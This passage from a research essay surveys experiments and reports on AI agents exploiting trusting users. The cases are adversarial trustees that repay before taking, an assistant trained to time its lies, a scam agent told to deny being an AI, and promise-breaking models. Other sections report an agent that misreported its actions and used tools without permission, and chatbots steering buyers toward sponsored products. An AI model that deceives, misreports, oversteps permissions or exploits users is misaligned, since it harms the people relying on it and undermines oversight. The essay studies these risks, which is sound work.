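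| Machines that return nothing | Average return from a machine | Best choice on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | A machine |
| 20% | 15.4 | A machine |
| 40% | 11.5 | A person |
| 50% | 9.6 | A person; a machine is worse than keeping the points |

If fewer than about 36% of the machines defect, a selector who knows the averages exactly should choose machines, even though some of them will take everything. Above that share, she should avoid all machines, including the generous ones. Disclosing only that a partner is a machine can correct her opinion of machines as a group, but it cannot protect her from a particular machine that defects.

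Rare defections would be harder to learn about. In ten rounds, a selector sees about ten decisions by bots, including bots she did not pick. If bots defect 2% of the time, there is roughly an 80% chance that she sees no defection. The icon would then make her more trusting, especially if she had learned to believe bots' promises. If the bots defected only when more money was at stake, she would get no warning from small-stakes rounds, however many she played.

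If machines defected, hiding that they were machines would probably do a different kind of harm. If selectors again confused machines with people, they would blame people for some of the machines' defections and might stop investing in either. Disclosure would then protect people's reputation, even if it did little to identify the machines that defect.

People adjust when all the machines they meet behave badly, as they did with Wang and colleagues' selfish agents. When only some machines behave badly, people could overreact to a single bad one. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked 684 people to read about an assistant called Ezal, who in one version deliberately downloaded malicious software at work. Readers thought worse of AIs in general when the story described Ezal as an AI, but not of humans in general when it described Ezal as a human.

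These were ratings of a fictional assistant, with no money at stake. The comparison also depended on how broadly the group was defined. In an earlier experiment with 720 people, Manoli and colleagues asked about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants instead of all AIs or all humans. One bad assistant damaged its group's reputation about equally whether it was a chatbot or a person. Trustors in Tan and colleagues' experiment, who played for several rounds, reacted less to a loss from an AI than to one from a person. It is therefore unclear whether a few defecting machines would make people too suspicious of other machines or not suspicious enough.

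More specific information would help selectors more than the label "AI". A record of each machine's past returns would let them avoid the defectors, as long as the machines kept behaving the same way. Disclosure could also cover what a machine is trying to achieve. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in one-shot markets where consumers have either a big or a small problem and only the expert they approach can tell which. The expert can exploit this by providing too little treatment, providing too much or charging for treatment he did not provide.

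Human experts in these markets could hand their decisions to a language model and, in some versions, choose its objective. They mostly chose self-interest or an objective that favours the total gain to expert and consumer. When consumers could see the objective, experts with less selfish models won business from experts with self-interested models and from those who made their own decisions, and these markets outperformed all-human ones. When consumers could not see it, the improvement disappeared. Erlei's consumers saw the objective that the expert had actually set. A stated objective would be much less useful if the machine did not reliably follow it.

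## Tests of machines that exploit people

In most of the experiments so far, the machine copied human choices, followed a simple script or ran on a language model that turned out to be generous. It wasn't built to exploit the person it played with. To find out how much a machine could take from people, researchers have to train one to exploit them.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, worked out a way to do this. A program that learns by trial and error needs far more games than human participants could play with it, so they trained it on a simulated person:

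1. They recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each person's next move from her earlier moves and their results.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, against this network for hundreds of thousands of steps. The adversary earned a reward when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted, and it learned which moves brought the most reward over a whole game.
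3. They had new participants play against the finished adversary.

### Steering a simple choice

In one test, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one side, the target, as often as possible, but it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each side over the whole game. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the about 50% one might expect when both sides have equal rewards.

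The adversary did this by putting the target's rewards where people would find them and using up the other side's rewards when people were unlikely to look there. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try on the other side, so the adversary put a reward on the other side just after they left it.

Such steering need not reduce people's rewards much. Someone who always chooses the target wins 25 rewards, the same as the average for someone who chooses at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the machine influenced people than that it harmed them.

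The tactics also depended on the opponent the adversary had trained against. The adversary trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, while an adversary trained on that algorithm got it to do so 73% of the time.

In a second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual player. People still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

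### A trustee that repays before it takes

The third test was a ten-round trust game. People played the trustor and had 20 units, worth a cent each, in every round. The amount they sent was tripled, and a machine trustee returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it.

Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that chose among these five options at random. People generally sent more after a generous return. The network trained to predict their choices had only three recurrent units (the parts that carry information from one round to the next), according to the study's supplement.

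They then trained two trustees against this network. The first, which played with 209 new participants, learned to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds. It made high repayments early on, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

When someone sent very little in the early rounds, this selfish trustee returned up to 75% of the tripled amount. For example, if she sends 4 units, the trustee receives 12 and returns 9, so she gains 5. If this persuades her to send all 20 units in a later round, the trustee can keep all 60 it receives, more than six times the 9 it returned earlier.

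The selfish trustee earned significantly more from people than the random one did. In simulations, versions trained with different settings earned roughly 260 to 300 units over the ten rounds, and the final version earned slightly less with people than in simulation. A trustor who never sent anything would have finished with 200 units. The players' combined earnings are 200 units plus two for every unit the trustor sends, so if the trustee finishes with 280, the trustor finishes with less than 200 unless she has sent at least 140.

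The random trustee was fairly easy to beat, however, because it returned half of the tripled money on average, whereas human trustees return about 37%. Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare the selfish trustee with an experienced human swindler, or with a simple rule such as returning a third until the last round and then nothing. Their experiment shows that a machine can learn from data when to repay and when to take, but not that it does so better than a person or a simple rule would.

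The second trustee, which played with 155 people, learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It left a smaller earnings gap than the random or selfish trustee did. When someone sent 10 units, it returned around 30% of the tripled amount, so that each player had about 20.

This fair trustee also had to win people's trust, because it could equalize earnings only if the trustor sent at least 5 units. A trustor who sends 4 still has 16, while the trustee gets at most 12, even if it returns nothing. Like the selfish trustee, the fair one made high repayments in the early rounds to persuade cautious people to send more.

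Two trustees could both make generous early repayments to a trustor, even though one would later take her money and the other would share it. Checking a machine's past returns does not protect her if its developers trained it to build a good record first.

### An assistant that times its wrong answers

In a trust game, the trustor sees how much her partner returned. Advice is harder to judge because honest advisers also make mistakes. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an AI assistant that exploited this difficulty.

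Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an assistant. In each round, the players first answered alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team's score was the number of points given to correct answers. After each round, the players learned the correct answer.

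For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the players knowing. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate member if that person was wrong in that round, so the wrong answer had the support of the player the others had most reason to believe.

Every lie costs the assistant some trust, so it has to predict how much it can afford. One version used a formula from research on how people learn to trust robots. Average trust after *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones is

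(1 + *as*) / (2 + *as* + *bf*),

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly people react to right and wrong answers. If both are 1, trust is 75% after eight right answers and two wrong ones, and another wrong answer lowers it only to 69%. The second version replaced the formula with a neural network trained on how teams had actually divided their points.

The version with the network lowered its 13 teams' scores by a statistically significant amount compared with the first ten rounds. Scores also fell for the 12 teams that faced the other version, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12), although the abstract describes both versions as effective. The network's advantage as an attacker was also statistically significant. An updated abstract of *Learning to Lie*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds that the formula predicted people's trust almost as well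 as the network did.

Musaffar and colleagues did not test teams whose assistant stayed honest for all 25 rounds or lied at random. Some of the fall in scores could therefore have come from tiredness, or from the number of wrong answers rather than their timing. The difference between the two versions is stronger evidence that predicting trust helped, because both groups of teams would have become tired.

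Teams facing the network version became suspicious and gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this happened only after the assistant had done significant harm. The players also did not learn to rely more on their best teammate, possibly because the assistant had so often backed that person's mistakes.

Musaffar and colleagues also gave four language models the teams' records and chat logs and asked them to divide the points. All four scored significantly lower once the attack began. The scores of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell the most, mainly because they had been the highest before the attack. These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) proposes a method for finding such weaknesses in the decisions of language-model agents.

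The trivia game shows immediately who was right. The assistant needed this feedback to predict trust, and players needed it to become suspicious. In work where nobody learns the right answer for months, it would be harder for an assistant to time its lies, but also harder for people to notice them.

### Looking for signs of steering

An outside auditor might notice manipulation that its targets miss. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding such manipulation in records of people's choices. They studied two of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, the choice between two options and the key-pressing task.

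Researchers fitted a very small neural network to people's choices and calculated where a person's preference for an option would settle if they kept choosing it without a reward. In the choice task, the preference settled at −0.24 under ordinary rewards and at +1.11 when an adversary assigned the rewards. If these values are the log-odds of choosing the option, its probability rose from about 44% to 75%. Repeated unrewarded choices would normally leave the option slightly less attractive than the alternative, but people facing the adversary would keep choosing it.

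To audit a real service, George and colleagues would fit such a network to each user's history and flag anyone whose settling point lay outside the normal range. The auditor would need those histories, but the company suspected of steering its users would usually control them. The auditor would also need data from people who had not been steered. Even then, a user's preference may shift because she has found something better.

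George and colleagues also found that people's earlier behaviour predicted how susceptible they would be to the adversary, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% resisted it, and these people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. Such predictions could help an auditor protect the most susceptible users or help a manipulator choose targets.

### A week of messages from a supposed person

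These adversaries had only a few moves and could not hold a conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested a language model in a setting much closer to real exploitation, the romance-baiting scam. In this kind of scam, criminals spend weeks building an emotional bond with someone by text message, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

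For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. The researchers said both partners were human, but one was a language-model agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Its instructions were to deny being an AI if asked. It waited before replying, added small typing errors and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the researchers allowed only platonic conversation.

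On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The language model succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the language model more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but reliability ratings did not differ significantly.

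The difference in compliance is uncertain because the study had so few participants. A standard test for paired data gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many of the four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the language model. Ten other people enrolled but dropped out before the end, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study.

The comparison may also have favoured the language model. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who sent the messages as part of their regular work. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the language model recommended a productivity tool. Participants sent the language model 70% to 80% of all their messages, and some described it as a good listener. It may have done better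 mainly because it was more attentive than a busy employee.

Participants believed they were trusting a person, which limits what the study shows about trust in machines. The result reflects the language model's behavior without the effect of a machine label. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards and offered to delete their data. Real victims get no such explanation, and scammers have an incentive to ignore any rule requiring them to disclose that they use a machine.

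Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of these insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily, typically to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. None reported a fully automated scam, and senior staff still handled the final stage of taking the money. Many scam victims may therefore already be dealing with a person using a language model, a combination the experiment did not test.

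### Whom a language model repays

The scam agent had instructions to win people's trust and use it. Yan and colleagues studied what language models do with trust when they have no such instructions. In their tests of 20 models, GPT-4.1 predicted returns close to the human average and GPT-5.2 predicted lower ones. The researchers also varied the description of the trustor.

Researchers told GPT-4.1 that the trustor was, for example, a doctor, an AI or a particular public figure. Depending on the description, GPT-4.1 predicted an average return of 29.8% to 44.7% of the tripled money. A trustor who sends 10 points would get back about 9 at the lower rate, a small loss, and about 13 at the higher one.

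Yan and colleagues then used four invented trustors to separate the effect of warmth (good intentions towards others) from that of competence. The last column of the table shows their estimates converted into points.

| Description of the trustor | Predicted share returned | Points back after sending 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 18.4% | 5.5 |
| Competent but not warm | 20.1% | 6.0 |
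| Warm but not competent | 34.5% | 10.4 |
| Warm and competent | 44.8% | 13.4 |

Competence barely mattered unless the trustor was also described as warm. If GPT-4.1 actually repaid people this way, someone could lose money because of how a prompt described her, regardless of how she played.

Whether the model would do so is less clear, because Yan and colleagues asked it to predict what a trustee would return, not to act as one. In a separate check without these descriptions, GPT-4.1 did play the trustee, and its predictions correlated fairly closely with what it returned (0.82). But the calculation also used an example transaction that GPT-4.1 had just seen. When the researchers replaced its predictions with the assumption that every rate of return was equally likely, the correlation was still 0.79.

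In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied actual transfers, with the language model as trustor. They further trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about people who use AI assistants. One copy was trained on documents describing most users as wanting to help others, and another on documents describing most users as wanting to exploit others.

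Each copy then had $10 and could send some of it to another player. In one test, each copy received a record of ten earlier exchanges in which little money had come back. The record was the same whether a person or a random device decided the returns.

| What the training documents said about users | Sent to a person | Sent to a random device |
|---|---|---|
| Most want to help others | $4.30 | $5.40 |
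| Most want to exploit others | $0.08 | $7.19 |

Going by either record, a sender would probably lose most of the money. The copy trained on exploitative users still sent a large sum when a device decided the outcome and almost nothing when a person did. This resembles human betrayal aversion, but it came from training on about 12,000 invented documents. The effect was weaker in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which sent $3.50 to the device and $1.50 to the person after similar training.

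People who use AI got the worst treatment even when they had behaved well. After ten exchanges with generous returns, the Qwen copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent $7.30 to a partner described only as a person, but $3.70 to one described as a user of AI assistants. Kumar and colleagues did not test how much these models would return as trustees. If the same distrust affected returns, a user could not easily discover the cause, because she would not have seen the training documents.

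In another simulation, five language-model agents shared a limited resource. When one agent had received the training about exploitative users, all 15 groups used up the resource in less than 12 months. In every run, that agent's private plan for the first month was to mislead the others. When that agent's training was about helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year.

### Promises between models

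Experiments in which language models play only with each other can show whether a model's words predict its actions, but not how it would treat people. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models an announcement of what they would do in a one-shot game, then let them choose in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly to their own advantage.

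That figure may sound worse than it is, because the researchers wrote the announcements and used every possible one. Three of the six games had two options and the other three had six. A model that chose without regard to its supposed promise would break it half of the time with two options and five sixths of the time with six, or about 67% of the time if all the games count equally. The announcements therefore seem to have made the models slightly more likely to do what was announced. In most cases, a model that broke its promise did not mention this in its written reasoning, which suggests indifference to the promise more than a plan to deceive.

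In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own promises. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

How often the models broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the member who worked least, but it did so 61.9% of the time when one player had to take a loss for the whole group. GPT-5.2 broke its word 15.3% of the time in the first game and 96.7% of the time in one where diners split a restaurant bill equally. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the agent's private plan usually already included announcing one thing and doing another.

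Breaking a promise did not always hurt anyone. In a game where diners split the bill, each is tempted to order an expensive meal because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2's and Llama 4 Maverick's agents both nearly always broke their word about what they would order, so a count of lies alone would make the two models look equally untrustworthy. But GPT-5.2's agents ordered expensive meals, which left everyone worse off than if they had all ordered cheap ones. Llama 4 Maverick's agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, so the whole group did better.

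When different models played together, some treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. This made their earnings unequal from the first round, and the earnings gap remained after ten rounds.

Apologies can be equally unreliable. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended, then let each model apologise before its next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, yet continued to defect even when the partner cooperated. In a second experiment, models could offer compensation with an apology. When one side had defected and then apologised with compensation, both models in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs cooperated next, but this did not happen in Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3 pairs.

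Other models cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, while Gemma and Falcon did so more than 87% of the time. These models cooperated about as often whether or not a partner could reciprocate later, so a selfish partner could easily exploit them.

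### From the ability to exploit to the tendency

In the clearest cases of exploitation, the machines were designed to exploit people. Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the selfish trustee for earning money, Musaffar and colleagues rewarded the assistant for lowering scores, and the scam agent followed methods that criminals use. These experiments measure how well a machine can exploit people when someone wants it to, but not how often an ordinary assistant would do so unprompted.

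There is less evidence about whether models tend to exploit people without being told to, and it is mostly more reassuring. GPT-4o returned far more than people did when it received no advice on strategy, and the selfish agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment had prompts that told them to be selfish. But neither experiment tested a model with its own incentive to exploit people, such as a goal from its training that conflicted with its partner's interests.

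Behaviour in one game is also a poor guide to behaviour in another. If Claude Opus 4.6 can keep every promise in one simple game and break most of its promises in another, neither result is strong evidence of what it would do with someone's savings or email account. The amount at stake may matter too. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models trust each other with money more readily when the stakes are low.

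Games could overstate or understate how much a model would exploit real users. A model may recognise a textbook game and play the selfish strategy that theory prescribes, yet treat real users well because its developers trained it to help them. Another may behave well in games because it recognises a test. A high score also need not mean that a model is loyal. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models cooperate and betray in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but scores them mainly by how much they earn, so a model can do well through successful betrayal.

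A more informative test would give an ordinary assistant a long task for a real user and, at some point, a chance to gain at that user's expense. Researchers would need to vary how much it could gain and whether it had reason to think anyone was watching. The task would also have to run long enough, because someone who saw only the first few repayments by Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish trustee might well have called it trustworthy.

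## Deploying agents that could defect on their users

An agent that shops, books or negotiates for someone acts as a trustee. The user lets it make a decision, and sometimes spend a budget, and often cannot tell whether she got what she should have. She may lose out because the operator, the company that runs the agent, earns more from choices that are bad for her, because the model departs from its instructions, or because an outsider, such as a seller, has influenced it.

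### Operators that earn a commission

Conflicts of interest are common in online shopping. Shopping sites often charge sellers a share of the price, so they profit more when people buy a pricier version of the same product (*Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, 2026). Chatbots are acquiring similar incentives. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and users could avoid it by paying for a better plan or accepting fewer free messages a day (*Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026).

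Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far a chatbot can steer real shoppers. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and which books it had favoured.

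| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

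Instructing the models to persuade had a large effect on people's choices, while conversation alone made little difference. The models praised the sponsored books and described the others flatly or with caveats. People's choices were more closely related to how the models described the other books than to the praise.

This experiment is better evidence of influence than of harm. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that participants in the different conditions were about equally willing to give up their chosen book for $1. Because the sponsorship was random, a sponsored book was about as likely to suit a reader as any other.

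The loss is easier to see when the sponsored product costs more. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models that recommended flights to simulated customers. The operator's instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour airlines that paid a commission. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

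Those models now have successors, which may behave differently. No one bought a ticket, and no experiment has yet measured how much real buyers lose when a chatbot steers them towards a worse deal.

### A model that went ahead without permission

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. Astra was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

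Both faults remove a user's protection. She may have only the agent's own account of what it did, and if that account is false, she cannot learn from experience whether to trust the agent. Neither fault is necessarily defection in the strict sense, because the reports do not show that the model gained anything at a user's expense.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at completing long tasks without help. Users have more reason to delegate to an agent like this and fewer occasions to check its work.

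### Sellers that influence someone else's agent

A seller can profit by influencing a buyer's agent even if the agent's operator is honest. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents penalized products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those that the shopping platform endorsed. Such endorsements can serve the platform's commercial interests just as well as open advertising.

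In tests of shopping agents, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models bought very different products from the same selection. A seller who learns what sways a popular model could therefore win many sales at once. A cruder attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent will read.

These influences can work without any false statement. For instance, adding fees late in a purchase can make an offer look cheaper than it is. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents against such tactics by keeping the user's preferences constant, changing the platform's incentives and checking whether the agent still gets the best outcome for the user.

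### A worse deal that few people noticed

The most realistic trial of agents negotiating for people shows how hard a loss can be to notice, although it did not involve deliberate defection. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene once the market opened. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version that counted.

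Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, without telling them. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku.

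Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the results of all four markets before ranking them.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a few dollars may not have mattered much to them. But an agent that deliberately held back could leave its user with the same slightly worse deal, and the user would usually have no second market to compare it with.

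### What an operator loses by defecting

An operator that cares only about profit gains by defecting when

*g* > *p* × *V*,

where *g* is the extra money it makes now, *p* is the chance that the user leaves as a result, and *V* is the future profit it would lose if she left.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator earns $10 a month from each user, and 10% of users leave each month for unrelated reasons. The operator can then expect a current user to bring in $9 of profit next month, $8.10 the month after and so on, for a total of $90. Steering that user to a more expensive product would earn the operator an extra $5 this month.

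| How users react | Chance that she leaves | Expected future loss | Does gaining $5 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many leave after a defection | 0.35 | $31.50 | No |
| Hardly anyone leaves | 0.01 | $0.90 | Yes |
| 35% of those who notice leave, but only 15% notice | 0.05 | $4.73 | Yes, barely |

The 0.35 comes from Kormylo's main experiment, in which a warning of betrayal reduced use of the human adviser by about 35% but barely changed use of the algorithm. It is only a rough guide to scale, because it measures a drop in use after a warning rather than customers leaving after a betrayal. The 15% is close to the share of participants in Salvi and colleagues' study who reported any steering when the chatbot hid it.

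The same condition applies to an operator that defects every month. An honest operator earns a total of $100 from the average user, counting the current month. An operator that always defects earns only about $36 if each defection has a 35% chance of losing the user, but about $138 if that chance is 1%. As the last row shows, users who rarely notice betrayal do little to deter it, even if they react strongly when they do notice.

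The argument also applies when the operator does not profit from the agent's misconduct. If a fault in the model would make a user leave with probability *p*, preventing it is worth up to *p* × *V* per user, which is $31.50 in the first case and 90 cents in the second. An operator whose users rarely leave after a machine betrays them has less reason to pay for testing or for defences against dishonest sellers.

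This calculation leaves out important reasons not to deploy an agent that could defect. One newspaper investigation can expose a defection to every user at once. A company may also fear lawsuits or want to avoid harming people, and OpenAI gave up a release before any customer could react to the model. On the other hand, users with no better alternative are less likely to leave, whatever they feel.

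Many people reject an AI's low offers even when doing so costs them money, so the premise that users neither fear nor punish machine betrayal is also only partly true. However, people often react less to a machine than to a person, which reduces the operator's expected loss but does not eliminate it.

### When less fear helps users

Fear of betrayal can also cost users money, as it did when Kormylo's participants avoided a human adviser whose advice was usually worth taking. If most agents give good advice, users who do not worry about betrayal will do better than those who do.

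People also withdraw from machines once they have a reason to, as teams did from the assistant that lied in the trivia game. So even if users in a trial cannot identify a bad agent beforehand, they may still leave it by the end.

Signs of this also appear in shopping and advertising. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the study had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by about five percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade. Roughly 35% had kept their book beforehand, so about one in seven of those people changed their minds. The drop in the search condition was only 1.2 points and could be due to chance. *Monetizing Intelligence* also cites an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement lowered trust in the AI, and a survey in which some users said advertising would make them less willing to use personalised features.

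These reactions give operators a reason to limit advertising, but they all depend on users finding out. They protect users less when the operator hides a conflict of interest, or when the agent does slightly worse than it could on every purchase.

### What agents must disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but not this duty. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

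The European Commission's guidelines (2026) go further for agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. It should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as when the user authorises an action. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that the guidelines are not binding, though regulators will probably follow them.

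Enforcement may be uneven. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Goodwin reports that the EU's own AI Office now supervises systems built on general-purpose models, so uneven enforcement may matter less for the largest assistants.

Disclosing that an agent is a machine does little to prevent defection, because people cannot tell from the label which machines will cheat. Disclosure can also reduce cooperation with honest machines. If people fear betrayal less from a program than from a person, the label could make them less careful.

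Disclosing whom an agent acts for is more useful than disclosing that it is an AI, especially to the person on the other side of a deal. But it does not reveal who pays the operator. A travel assistant could truthfully say that it acts for the user while its operator earns a commission on the flight it recommends. The European Commission also places recommender systems outside the duty to disclose AI.

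### Disclosing or removing a conflict of interest

A "Sponsored" label addresses the commission, but Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that it protects users only weakly. With the label and a warning, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. Given the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to a slight increase. The researchers also ran the two conditions a few weeks apart, so the groups may have differed a little.

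Participants learned from the label that someone had paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot was playing down the other books for the same reason. Judging by Erlei's markets, a disclosure works better when it describes the agent's objective and users can switch to a competitor.

An operator also cannot leave disclosure to the model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose a recommendation's sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 98% of the time. A notice built into the interface would at least appear every time.

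Removing the conflict of interest has better support. When the chatbot showed sponsored books first but was not instructed to persuade, participants chose them about as often as with the search engine. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial objectives. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a compatible arrangement in which a general assistant advises the buyer and each merchant has its own sales agent with a clearly disclosed commercial role.

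Separation would not stop a model from exceeding its instructions or a seller from manipulating the model. It would also cost the operator money, which the operator would have to recover elsewhere, most likely through subscriptions.

### Reputation and liability

A reputation record could help users avoid bad agents, but user ratings would miss important problems. Participants in *Project Deal* could not tell that a weaker agent had cost them money, and Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish trustee repaid generously before it took everything. Tests would provide a better record if the assessor knew the best outcome for the user, as in *CAVEAT*, and could offer the agent larger rewards for defecting than it had been offered before.

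Such a record would have to apply to a particular version of a model. GPT-6.1 Astra performed worse than its predecessor on honesty and on asking permission, so anyone who relied on the earlier model's good results would have expected too much of the newer one. An operator can also change an agent's instructions overnight without changing the model.

Liability makes the operator expect a penalty for defection, even if the user stays or doesn't care that a machine betrayed her. In the example where hardly anyone leaves, the operator gains $5 and expects to lose 90 cents, so the expected penalty must be at least $4.10 to deter defection. If courts or regulators catch one defection in 100, the operator must pay at least $410 for each one they catch, and merely refunding the $5 would hardly deter it.

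Holding a firm responsible for its agent also gives people someone to blame who can pay compensation. Wu and colleagues mention the case of Air Canada, which eventually had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

In the United States, consumer law already covers part of the problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it looks like an objective ranking but hides that payment affects the order. An undisclosed commission in a chatbot's recommendations could fall under the same rule. Senators allege that Amazon's and Walmart's shopping chatbots obscure which products are made in the United States and have asked the FTC to investigate, according to TechSpot's *Senators urge FTC to investigate* (2026).

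Consumer law is a less obvious remedy when an agent makes an unauthorised deal but nobody meant to deceive the user. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist. Making the operator liable would give it a reason to limit the agent's spending, keep records and require approval for large purchases. But an operator that is liable whenever a third party manipulates its agent, however good its safeguards, may restrict useful agents too.

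### When people exploit the agent

An agent that never defects on its user can still fail that user by letting others exploit it. If people exploit purchasing and negotiating agents as they exploit cooperative machines in one-shot games, the agents' users will bear the losses.

Requiring an agent to say whom it represents could protect its user. Von Schenk and colleagues' participants were more generous to a machine when told that a human would benefit, and a seller may likewise be less willing to overcharge if they know that a particular person will pay. But the participants were still less generous than they were to a human partner, so an agent should not rely on the seller's goodwill.

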